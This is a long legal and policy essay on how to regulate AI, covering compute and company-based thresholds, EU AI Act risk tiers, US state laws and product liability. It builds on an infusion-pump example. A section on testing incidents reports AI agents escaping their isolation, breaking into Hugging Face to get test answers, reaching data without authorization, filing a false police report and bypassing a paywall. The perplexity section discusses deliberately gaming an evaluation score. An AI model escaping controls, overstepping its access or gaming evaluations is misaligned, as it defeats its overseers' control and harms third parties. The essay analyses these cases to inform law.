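Ball and Ramakrishnan think a law on frontier AI should apply based on characteristics of the company, and their best-known example is OpenAI's o1-mini. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning (rewarding good results) to reason at length before answering. The much smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A Microsoft paper, which Ball and Ramakrishnan cite but warn may be wrong, put o1-mini at about 100 billion parameters. By the formula above, a model of that size would need around 167 trillion training tokens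 to reach the threshold, over ten times as many as in the earlier example.

These models also perform better on many tasks when they have more time to work, so the computing they use while answering (inference compute) can raise their capability after training ends. A threshold based on training compute does not capture that increase. It also treats a hundred small models working together as separate models.

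Training compute is also hard to count. Developers use existing models to generate training data, restart failed runs and try techniques that turn out to be useless, and a regulator has to decide which of these uses of compute to count. SB 53 settles part of this by including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total. It doesn't mention compute used for generating synthetic data or for failed runs.

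A more basic argument is that some dangers don't come from any one model. A foreign government might steal an algorithm, an employee might sabotage the company's security systems, or managers might quietly abolish an internal safety check. Two models could also be more dangerous together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company with a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model that has it.

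Their sample law would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year or plans to do so in the current one. Such a company might have to report regularly on new capabilities in anything it is training, storing or using. Nobody would need to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. They also reject a law that applies only once a model shows dangerous capabilities, because it would reward companies for not looking for them.

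The argument about risks inside the company is the most convincing. The o1-mini example is a little weaker, because the AI Act already lets the Commission designate a model below its threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expected the leading models to exceed any fixed threshold, which would leave regulators with too many models to watch. But California still has a gap for small models. A company with one frontier model and enough revenue must publish a framework, but that framework has to cover only its frontier models, so a successor to o1-mini could fall outside it.

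A developer could try to avoid company-based rules by splitting itself into several firms, each below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that such a split would be easy to spot because there are so few frontier developers. SB 53 similarly counts affiliates' revenue together with the developer's own.

They admit that they have no very good answer if the ability to help design a biological weapon spreads to many small companies behind the frontier, most of which a spending threshold would miss. They suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, and worry that strict controls on possessing models would threaten personal liberty. In the findings at the start of SB 53, California's legislature similarly conceded that smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state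 may then need another law.

A developer's duties also depend on whether a law measures its size by spending or by revenue. A well-funded startup could spend billions of dollars on training before it sells anything. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover it, but under California's revenue test it would have to provide only the short transparency report and incident reports.

Open weights are a problem for both approaches. SB 53 treats making weights available for download as deployment, so the original developer must publish its report by the time it releases them. Anyone can later remove the safeguards with a little training. A firm that does this is not a frontier developer under SB 53 unless its own computing meets the threshold, and it would probably spend far too little to meet a company-based test. SB 1047 would have covered some firms that modified other people's models,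 but only if they spent more than $10 million, and removing safeguards can cost much less.

California and New York combine the two approaches. They use compute to determine which companies are covered and revenue to determine how much those companies must do, and several duties concern the company's own conduct, such as its security and its internal use of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote before SB 53 passed that combining a model trigger with company duties could be a sensible intermediate step. This combination suits the risks at the largest companies reasonably well. To cover a dangerous model held by a small firm, a legislature would need a trigger based on the model's capabilities and a way to make the firm find out what those capabilities are.

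### The dispute over perplexity

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a different way to measure models. They want AI companies to agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

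Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. For a passage of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives the correct token a probability of one in eight every time has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options. A perfect predictor would score 1. Unlike a compute threshold, this measure would pick up a model that became a better predictor through cleverer training with the same amount of computing.

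Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning.

The objection about reinforcement learning looks strong. The first stage of training teaches a model to predict text, which directly lowers its perplexity. Reinforcement learning can reward something else, such as writing a program that passes its tests, and may make the model far more capable without improving its predictions. A company near the limit could keep improving its models this way, so a perplexity limit would have much the same weakness that o1 exposed in compute thresholds. Gaming is a particular worry because a company near the limit would want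 a poor score, and it might get one by making the model worse at predicting the test passages and little else. Perplexity might still be useful as one measure among several, but it would be a weak legal trigger by itself.

### Incidents during testing and internal use

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. According to California, the incident involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents accessed five customer datasets.

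California sued OpenAI on November 16. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attorney general's office alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards while experimenting with its models, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. According to Xinhua, the state also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

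Four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX that month, citing other cases. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes how an OpenAI agent tried to hack a university's digital library and another agent accessed an Australian government healthcare database without authorization. It also describes how Anthropic's models sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, as it announced in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

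These incidents are the clearest case for a duty on the developer. The models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental, so there was no product for a safety authority to approve and no business customer to share responsibility. The agents broke in and read data, which left no artifact like the pump's firmware for an inspector to test years later. An investigator would have to rely largely on logs held by OpenAI and Hugging Face.

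Current developer laws still fit the attack poorly. SB 53 applies to unreleased models because its definition depends on training. But most of its categories of "critical safety incident" require a death, a bodily injury or a realized catastrophe, and access to five datasets falls far short of that. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI could dispute each condition. It may therefore not have had to report an intrusion by hundreds of agents under the state's AI safety law.

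The attorney general's complaint cites the broader Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance on its first page. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and allows a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the total would be large only if the court counted a great many violations. The state is also asking for orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices, which could matter more than the money. SB 53 might still help in a case like this if a company had violated its own published framework or misled the public about it.

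The AI Act probably has a gap here too. It excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. A test that was supposed to stay inside a sealed environment would not clearly count as real-world testing.

Members of Congress responded to the attack with a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. If the state's account is right, a shutdown power would have done little in July, because nobody at OpenAI knew there was anything to shut down. A duty to monitor agents during tests, and to report any escape even if no one is hurt, would address the problem more directly.

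### Ordinary flaws in generated code

A developer could comply with SB 53 without measuring how often its model writes faulty code. An error such as a missing unit conversion does not count as helping with a weapon, committing a crime autonomously or escaping control. The law also counts a cyberattack or crime only if the model acted without human oversight, and an engineer who requests and reviews code provides that oversight. Even a widespread flaw would probably fall outside the law, because its definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 victims in a single incident. If one model's error reached 40 products and injured hundreds of people, the injuries would usually occur in separate incidents. The RAISE Act uses the same definition.

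The AI Act comes closer, because its definition of systemic risk includes harm to public health or safety that can spread at scale along the supply chain, which fairly describes a coding error repeated in many companies' products. However, the risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and less advanced models make such errors too. The Code of Practice names four systemic risks, and faulty code is not among them. Signatories must also look for others, but a company could reasonably decide that faulty code isn't one.

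Incident reporting duties may cover more than the testing duties. The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to certain harms, including a person's death. Under the Code, a developer reports a death within 10 days of establishing or reasonably suspecting that its model was involved. "Indirectly" could plausibly cover a death caused by a pump running code that the model wrote, though a developer might answer that the pump malfunctioned, not the AI system.

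There are sound reasons to keep ordinary bugs out of laws on catastrophic risk. California's emergency office could do little with thousands of reports about coding errors, and Ball and Ramakrishnan rightly want scarce technical expertise to go to the most serious dangers. Developers also can't tell which errors matter without knowing the product. These reasons are weaker when a developer has discovered that its model repeatedly makes a particular mistake, because it may be the only company that knows. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not require it to warn anyone in that situation. The AI Act requires developers to document a model's limitations for firms that build the model into their own AI systems, but not for firms that only use it to write code.

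Suppose the engineer wrote the infusion pump's dose-limit routine with a frontier model from a large developer. In California, the developer would have published a safety framework and a transparency report, neither of which had to mention unit conversion. If a nurse's mistaken entry led to a fatal overdose, the death would not count as a critical safety incident, and the developer would not have to report it even if it knew the cause. The same will be true under New York's law from January. In the EU, the developer might have to report the death, but only once it suspected a link to its model, and these rules don't require the pump maker or the hospital to tell the developer about the death. The pump maker has no duties under any of the three laws because it didn't train a model. If the engineer had used a small model below the thresholds, the EU reporting duty normally wouldn't apply either.

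## Duties on the deployment: risk tiers by use

The infusion pump is dangerous because of what its code does in a hospital, so a law that attaches duties to particular uses of AI seems to fit it better than a law on frontier models. The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed set of such duties. They are separate from the Act's rules on general-purpose models and apply regardless of the model's size or its developer's wealth.

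### How the AI Act sorts uses by risk

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, such as social scoring. It allows high-risk systems if they meet a long list of requirements. For some other systems, such as chatbots, the main requirement is to tell users that they are dealing with AI. The rest face almost no requirements.

A system's risk level usually depends on its "intended purpose", which Article 3 defines as the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A provider therefore has a good deal of control over how the law treats its product. A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways.

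The product route, in Article 6(1), has two conditions. First, the AI system must be a product covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as those on lifts, toys and medical devices, or be intended as a safety component of such a product. Second, that product must need a conformity assessment by an independent organization. An infusion pump meets the second condition because EU medical device law requires such an organization, called a notified body, to assess devices in its risk class.

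A component counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce a danger, or if its failure would endanger people or property. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) use a household gas appliance as an example. An AI system that makes the burner more efficient has no safety purpose, but it is still a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide or start a fire. A system that only learns when the family likes the heating on is not a safety component.

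The other route is a list of uses in Annex III. It covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, such as credit and emergency care
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- courts and elections

A system on this list does not count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exception never applies to a system that profiles people. Writing software is not on the list.

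### What providers and deployers must do, and when

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, check the quality of its training data, keep technical documentation, and design the system so that it records events and people can oversee it. The system must be accurate, robust and secure against attack. The provider must have the system assessed before sale, monitor it afterward and report serious incidents. The deployer has lighter duties. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep the system's logs and tell the provider about problems. The maximum fine for breaching these duties is the same as for providers of general-purpose models.

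None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the duties for Annex III systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for regulated products from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. The regulation entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

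The delay came partly because companies still lacked technical standards on how to comply. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

The new dates matter for products that stay in use for many years. A high-risk system already on the market when its rules start to apply is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. A hospital could buy a pump with a built-in AI system in July 2028 and use it until 2038 without the high-risk rules ever applying to it.

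The amendments also changed how the Act fits with older safety laws. Industrial machinery will get its AI requirements through the EU's machinery law instead of directly from the Act. Medical devices stay under both the Act and medical device law, but the Commission must specify by August 2027 where it will limit the Act's duties because a product law already gives equal protection.

### Whether the coding assistant is high-risk

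The pump maker's engineer used a general coding assistant, which is probably not a high-risk system even though its mistake could kill a patient.

The main obstacle is the word "component". The European Commission's draft describes a safety component as part of a regulated product, or meant to be. The assistant is never part of the pump, because it runs on a server while the engineer writes code, and the pump works without it. It is also not a medical device in its own right, since its provider does not intend it for a medical purpose. Under the draft, a remote service can be high-risk, but that makes most sense for a service the product relies on while it is running.

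The first of two arguments the other way comes from a July amendment, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. Under the new Article 6(1a), systems used only for non-safety aspects of things like user assistance and automation are not safety components. But under Article 6(1b), AI systems whose failure would endanger health and safety "shall qualify as safety components". Read alone, Article 6(1b) could cover an assistant that writes dangerous pump code, but its opening words tie it to the exclusion in Article 6(1a), and Article 6(1) still requires the system to be intended as a safety component of a product. Legislators who wanted to narrow the category are also unlikely to have extended it to every tool used to build a product.

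The other argument, from the Commission's draft, is that a provider that markets a general-purpose system for all kinds of work, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, is treated as intending those uses too, particularly if they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes it. This could make many general assistants high-risk, since people can easily ask them to sort job applications, which is an Annex III use. But it doesn't settle the pump case, because writing firmware would itself have to be a high-risk use. Even an assistant advertised specifically for pump firmware would probably fall outside Article 6(1).

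The draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission published the draft on May 19, before the amendments, and planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. A sentence about development tools in the final version would remove much of the doubt.

The Act's territorial scope does depend partly on outputs. The Act applies to providers and deployers outside the EU if people use their system's output inside it. If the engineer worked in Boston and the pump were sold in Berlin, the code could bring the assistant within the Act's territorial scope, but it wouldn't make the assistant high-risk.

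### Whether the finished routine is an AI system

The dose-limit routine is part of the pump, and its sole purpose is to prevent overdoses. If it were an AI system, it would clearly be a safety component.

Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that is designed to work with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as decisions that can influence its surroundings. The routine meets much of this definition. It runs on a processor and controls a motor by blocking a dose without waiting for anyone's approval. It never adapts, but the definition doesn't require it to. It may not meet the inference requirement, because it only compares two numbers.

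According to Recital 12 in the Act's introductory explanation, the definition should not cover systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons". This seems to exclude ordinary software. But a model wrote the dose-limit routine, so its rules were arguably not defined solely by natural persons.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give this argument some support. They divide a system's life into a building phase and a use phase, and don't require every element of the definition to be present in both. They connect the phrase "infers how to generate outputs" with the building phase. The "basic data processing" they exclude follows fixed rules programmed by humans, with no learning, reasoning or modeling at any stage of the system's life. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply because the pump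 maker used machine learning to build the routine.

The better reading is still that the routine is not an AI system. Under Article 3, the system that receives the input must be the one that infers. The routine receives a dose rate from a nurse but infers nothing from it. The inference happened earlier, when the coding assistant worked out how to write the program from the engineer's request. According to the guidelines, the building phase concerns the techniques used to build *the system*. Their examples are systems that learn a task from data, such as a spam filter trained on labeled emails, and none is ordinary code written by a model.

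Something also doesn't meet the definition just because it falls outside an exclusion. A recital can help a court interpret an article but can't add a new category to it. Under the guidelines, classification should depend on a system's architecture and functionality, which would be identical if the engineer had typed the same lines by hand.

The practical consequences also weigh against the broad reading. Most professional developers already use AI coding tools or plan to, so a large share of new software, including payroll programs and website menus, could count as AI systems. Many of the high-risk requirements would also make little sense for the routine. For example, it has no training data for the pump maker to check.

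The case is harder if the model chooses the limits as well as writes the code. Suppose the pump maker gives it ten years of dosing records and asks for a safe maximum for each drug, and the engineer then fixes those numbers in the firmware. The finished code might look exactly like the original routine, so an inspector with only the compiled firmware could not tell which version was inside. But an AI technique has now derived the rule from data, which is close to what the guidelines describe. Engineers have long done something similar with decision trees, which a program learns from examples and then exports as plain if-then statements. The guidelines could be read either way here, because they also exclude systems whose performance a basic statistical rule could match.

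### Four versions of the pump

Small changes in how the pump maker uses AI lead to very different duties. The answers in this table apply to a pump that goes on sale after August 2, 2028. They are interpretations, since no court has ruled on these cases.

| How the pump maker uses AI | Does the pump contain an AI system? | Is that system high-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| A model writes the routine from the maker's own table of limits | Probably not | No |
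| A model derives the limits from dosing records, and an engineer fixes them in code | Arguable | Yes, if it is an AI system |
| A trained network in the firmware estimates a safe limit for each patient | Yes | Yes |
| The pump sends each dose to a general model for approval | Yes | Yes |

In the last two versions, the pump maker would normally be the provider, even if another company trained the model. According to the European Commission's draft, a business can take on a provider's duties by repurposing a general system in a way that makes it high-risk. The hospital would become a deployer and would need trained staff to oversee the AI.

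In the first version, the original pump, the pump maker is only the deployer of an ordinary coding assistant, and its main duty under the Act is to support its engineers' AI literacy. The July amendments weakened even that duty, which previously required companies to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. The hospital has no duties under the Act. The Act adds very little here to medical device law, which still covers the pump and all its software, including the routine, whoever or whatever wrote it.

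This result is defensible because a network that estimates a limit for each patient can behave unpredictably with an unusual patient, and the Act's requirements for testing, logs and human oversight address that. The fixed routine does the same thing every time, and engineers can read all of it. But the Act would not cover the unit error from the original example, and the rules on use would not require anyone to look for it.

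### The argument for regulating use

In February 2026 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published an article titled *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*. The strongest reason to regulate use is that the danger depends on the setting, which is also why safety engineers insist on a stated use. A detail that a model invents does no damage in a bedtime story but might in a patient's record, and rules on use can set strict requirements for patient records and none for bedtime stories. Such rules also avoid the weaknesses of compute thresholds.

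Industry regulators also know things an AI agency does not. A medical regulator knows how nurses enter doses and which mistakes they make. It can set conditions for one use of AI and tighten or relax them as evidence comes in.

Utah is trying this with prescriptions. On October 5, 2026, a state-approved pilot began letting an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions after the fact until the 500th patient, and then check a weekly sample.

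Some simple statistics show what these numbers can establish. If a physician checks *n* independent decisions and finds no serious errors, the highest error rate *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 100 patients without a serious error, the true rate could still be about 3%. After 500, it could be about 0.6%. That seems tolerable for acne creams, since most bad reactions are mild and a patient can stop using the cream, but not for a drug that can kill in one dose. The calculation assumes that the physician catches every error and that the AI stays the same. If the company switched to a new model after the 400th patient, much of the earlier evidence would no longer apply.

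Utah's approach works because the AI makes a separate decision for each patient and a doctor can check those decisions as they accumulate. The pump maker's use of AI ended when the engineer closed the coding assistant, before any patient used the pump. The state could sensibly require the maker to introduce the pump at a few hospitals first and review its logs, but that duty would attach to the pump and would be just as useful if a person had written the code.

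### State laws on high-risk uses

In May 2024, Colorado passed Senate Bill 24-205, the first broad U.S. state law on high-risk AI. It had much in common with the EU's Annex III. The act as passed covered AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about someone's education, job, loan, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or access to essential government services. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment based on characteristics such as race, age or disability. Deployers also had to assess the system's impact, tell people when it was involved and, where feasible, let them appeal to a human.

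In August 2025 legislators postponed the start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026, to give themselves time to revise the law. The 2024 text is therefore better evidence of how a state might regulate high-risk uses than of what companies must do now.

Other states have passed narrower laws. Since January 1, 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate in decisions such as hiring and promotion, and has required them to tell workers when they use AI for those decisions. A Texas law that took effect the same day prohibits, among other things, developing or deploying AI with the intent to encourage self-harm or discriminate unlawfully.

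None of these laws would do much about the pump. Colorado's act covered whether people get health care and on what terms, not whether a machine gives the right dose. Its definition of an AI system also required inference, so the finished routine would probably have fallen outside it for the same reason as in the EU. "High-risk" in American state law has mostly meant a high risk of unfair treatment, while older laws on products and professions still cover physical safety.

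### Who pays for rules on use

Critics object that rules on use affect far more people than rules on models. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, has argued that regulating by use or risk often reaches much further than regulating a specific technology, and gives the AI Act as an example. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks such rules lead to paperwork for everyone and eventually to surveillance of how everyone uses AI, whereas a company that builds models could deal with rules on the technology by itself. Dean Ball quotes both of them in *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, a May 2024 post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional.

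The surveillance prediction seems exaggerated. In its guidelines, the European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. The concern about cost is more serious, because companies still have to work out whether they are exempt. That is difficult when a general assistant's status can depend on the wording of its sales brochures. The European Parliament and Council themselves concluded that late standards and slow preparation by national governments had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

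A rule on models puts the cost on a few rich companies, and correcting a model's unit errors once is cheaper than having every pump maker catch them. But each maker would still have to pay to test its own pumps.

### Regulating use and regulating conduct

Ball, who later wrote the case for company-based regulation with Ketan Ramakrishnan, thinks Hammond and Mowshowitz confuse two approaches. A law on *use* sets rules for AI in a particular setting, such as a school or an insurance company, while a law on *conduct* prohibits an act, such as fraud, whatever tool the person used. Ball prefers laws on conduct, with updates where existing law is too burdensome or AI makes new crimes possible.

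Ball's example is emotion recognition. During the launch of GPT-4o, an OpenAI researcher pointed a phone camera at his own face and asked the model how he was feeling. The AI Act bans using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, so Ball wonders whether ChatGPT would be unlawful there. He sees no obvious reason why software should not be allowed to guess from a student's face that the student is bored, since a teacher may do the same.

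One reason for the ban, although it doesn't justify every part of it, is that a camera system can watch every face in a school all day and store the results, which a teacher can't do. People may reasonably object to that even if they don't mind a teacher's glance. Software sometimes changes the nature of an act by making it easy to do constantly, and a law written for human conduct can fail to account for that change. Ball is more persuasive about the difficulty of predicting every use in advance, since a general model will always have uses that the legislature didn't think of.

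A commenter under the post, apparently Hammond, accepted that rules on conduct would be better than the EU's approach. But he pointed out that such rules still cover more people than a compute threshold does, and that the post had not argued against using compute thresholds to choose which developers to oversee.

For the pump, a rule on conduct has a clear advantage because it applies equally to code from a model, a contractor or the maker's own staff. The law would forbid anyone to sell a pump without showing that its dose limit works, and nobody would have to decide whether the routine "infers" anything. Medical device law already works much like this. It also requires evidence before the sale, so a conduct rule can apply before anyone gets hurt, though Ball's examples of murder, theft and fraud might suggest otherwise.

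### General agents and the limits of intended purpose

The AI Act's method works best for a system with one job. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, often have no single job. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the Act assumes a system has clear limits when it is deployed, its risks stay fairly stable, and each company in the chain has a distinct role. They conclude that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk.

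They describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its Claude model run a small vending business in its office. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. An improved version with better oversight tools did much better in Anthropic's office. At the Wall Street Journal's offices, however, the same system, with the same intended purpose, lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

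That result partly supports rules on use, because the system's performance depended heavily on where it worked and who dealt with it. But it also shows that a stated purpose can be a poor predictor of what an agent will do. Ordinary systems can have this problem too. *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) draws on an assessment of a recruitment tool at a public-sector organization. It points out that users may adapt a system after delivery and that its documentation may not fully describe how they use it.

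The Commission's draft treats a general-purpose system as intended for high-risk uses unless the provider excludes them. According to Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems*, it may also treat several connected agents as one system, so that a company can't avoid the rules by dividing the work among them. Providers will probably respond by excluding high-risk uses throughout their documents. A customer who ignores the exclusion could then become the provider, with all of a provider's duties but much less knowledge of the model than the original provider has.

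Agents could also change the answer for the pump. Suppose the maker asks an agent to write the dose-limit routine, monitor the pumps over the hospital's network and install corrections when it finds problems. The agent would then be supervising a safety function while patients were connected to the pumps, not just helping with development, and a bad correction could reach every pump overnight. That agent would probably be a safety component, and therefore high-risk, even though the code it installed might still not be an AI system.

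## Product liability: when software, code and designs count as products

The AI Act provides fines but no general right to compensation for people who are harmed, such as a patient injured by an overdose. Product liability law fills much of that gap. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 directive and applies from December 9, 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable, so injured people don't have to prove carelessness. It expressly covers software, including AI systems, and it also covers some, but not all, of the files that AI models produce.

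### Products, defects and losses

Article 4 defines a product as any movable item, including electricity, raw materials, software and digital manufacturing files. Software counts whether the customer installs it on a device or uses it over the internet. A *component* is anything, tangible or intangible, integrated into a product or connected with it. Components include "related services", digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions, such as live traffic data for a navigation system. The pump is therefore a product and its firmware is a component, whoever or whatever wrote the code.

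A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public has a right to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use the product, including ordinary mistakes such as a machine operator's lapse of attention. A nurse who types a dose in the wrong unit makes this kind of mistake. The public can expect especially high safety from life-sustaining medical devices. A safety feature can also be defective simply because it fails to prevent the harm it exists to prevent, and the dose-limit routine is defective on that ground alone.

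Under the Directive, people but not companies can claim for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes purely financial losses, breaches of privacy, discrimination, damage to property used only for work, and the loss or corruption of data used even partly for work. The patient could recover medical costs and lost income, and compensation for pain where national law allows it. The hospital could not use the Directive to recover the price of its pumps, and the pump maker could not use it to make a software supplier pay for a recall.

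### Control after the sale

The 1985 rules suited products that left the factory in their final form. Under the new Directive, a manufacturer keeps control of a product for as long as it can supply software updates, directly or through another firm. During that time, it generally cannot avoid liability by showing that a software defect arose after the sale, or that the danger came from a missing safety update. If the pump maker had introduced the faulty routine in an update three years after selling the pump, it would still be liable. The Directive does not itself require updates, and a separate EU law sets cybersecurity duties for software makers.

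A later correction does not by itself prove that the earlier version was defective. If it did, the pump maker and the company behind the coding assistant would each have a reason to delay a fix.

Manufacturers also have a "development risk" defense. They are not liable if they prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while the product was under their control. The pump maker could not use this defense, because a single test in milligrams per hour would have revealed the defect. A model developer would have a better chance with a rare flaw in a neural network, although a known tendency to omit unit conversions would be easy to test for.

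### Which countries have acted

Each of the 27 member states has to write the directive into national law by December 9, because a directive does not apply directly. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's summary from late summer, listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress.

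Germany was among the twelve but has since finished. The Bundestag scheduled its vote for October 8 (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and the law applies from December 9 (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Other countries may also have acted since the summer. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured patient generally cannot rely on the Directive against a private company, though the courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible.

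The EU also had to correct the new directive's starting date. The original text covered products put on the market after December 9, and the old directive covered only those put on the market before that date, so neither would have covered a pump first sold on December 9. Reed Smith notes that the corrected text covers products put on the market after December 8. Pumps sold earlier stay under the old rules, even if hospitals use them until 2036.

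National laws will differ in ways that could affect the patient. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025), which the law firm Covington updated in August 2026, reports that Finland's draft omits the development risk defense, while Germany, the Netherlands and several others keep it. Denmark's draft lets a court order a defendant to compile new documents from information it already has. Finland and Sweden use less demanding wording for when a court may ease the burden of proof, and Reed Smith questions whether the Directive allows that.

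### Source code and manufacturing files

The Directive's introductory recitals treat digital manufacturing files differently from similar artifacts such as source code. Under Recital 13, information such as media files, e-books and "the mere source code of software" is not a product. Recital 16 also excludes ordinary digital files but counts digital manufacturing files as products. These files contain the information that a machine such as a 3D printer, lathe or mill needs to make a physical object automatically.

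Suppose the pump maker's engineer asks a general model for a printable design for the clamp that holds the drug tube, and for the dose-limit routine in C. A 3D printer turns the design into a clamp, and a compiler turns the code into firmware. Neither machine checks whether the file is safe. But a company that sells the clamp file is selling a product, while one that publishes the C code may only be publishing information.

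| Artifact | Status under the Directive |
|---|---|
| Compiled firmware | Product (software) |
| Source code printed in a programming tutorial | Information |
| Source code that a contractor delivers for use in the pump | Probably a component |
| File that controls a 3D printer or mill | Product |
| Written engineering advice | Information |
| Open-source library supplied non-commercially | Outside the Directive, but the pump maker is liable if it builds the library into the pump |

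There is a reasonable case for treating source code as information. Programmers publish it to teach and discuss ideas, and strict liability for every textbook example would discourage them. Treating source code differently from compiled software is harder to justify when a customer buys the code to run it. In languages such as Python, people normally distribute the source code itself, so there may be no separate compiled program for the law to cover.

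A more sensible test would be whether someone supplied the code for people to read or for a computer to run. The text is compatible with this test. According to Recital 13, software can cause damage through its execution and counts as a product however the customer receives it. The word "mere" also suggests that the exclusion is for code as text.

### When a supplier of source code is liable

A contractor who wrote the routine and delivered it as source code might be liable as the maker of a component. Article 8 covers the manufacturer of a defective component if the pump maker integrated the component and it made the pump defective. The definition of a component includes any intangible item and doesn't require the item to be a product by itself. Recital 36 adds that requirement for components integrated outside the product maker's control, which implies that it doesn't apply when the pump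 maker integrates the component.

The contractor could reply that Article 4 defines a manufacturer as someone who makes a *product*, and that source code is not one. That argument has some merit, but a court would probably be reluctant to accept it, because any supplier could then avoid liability by delivering source code instead of a compiled program.

A contractor has a stronger defense if the pump maker caused the problem, because a component maker is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the finished product's design or the product maker's instructions. If the pump maker's order omitted the units that nurses use, the contractor could point to that order.

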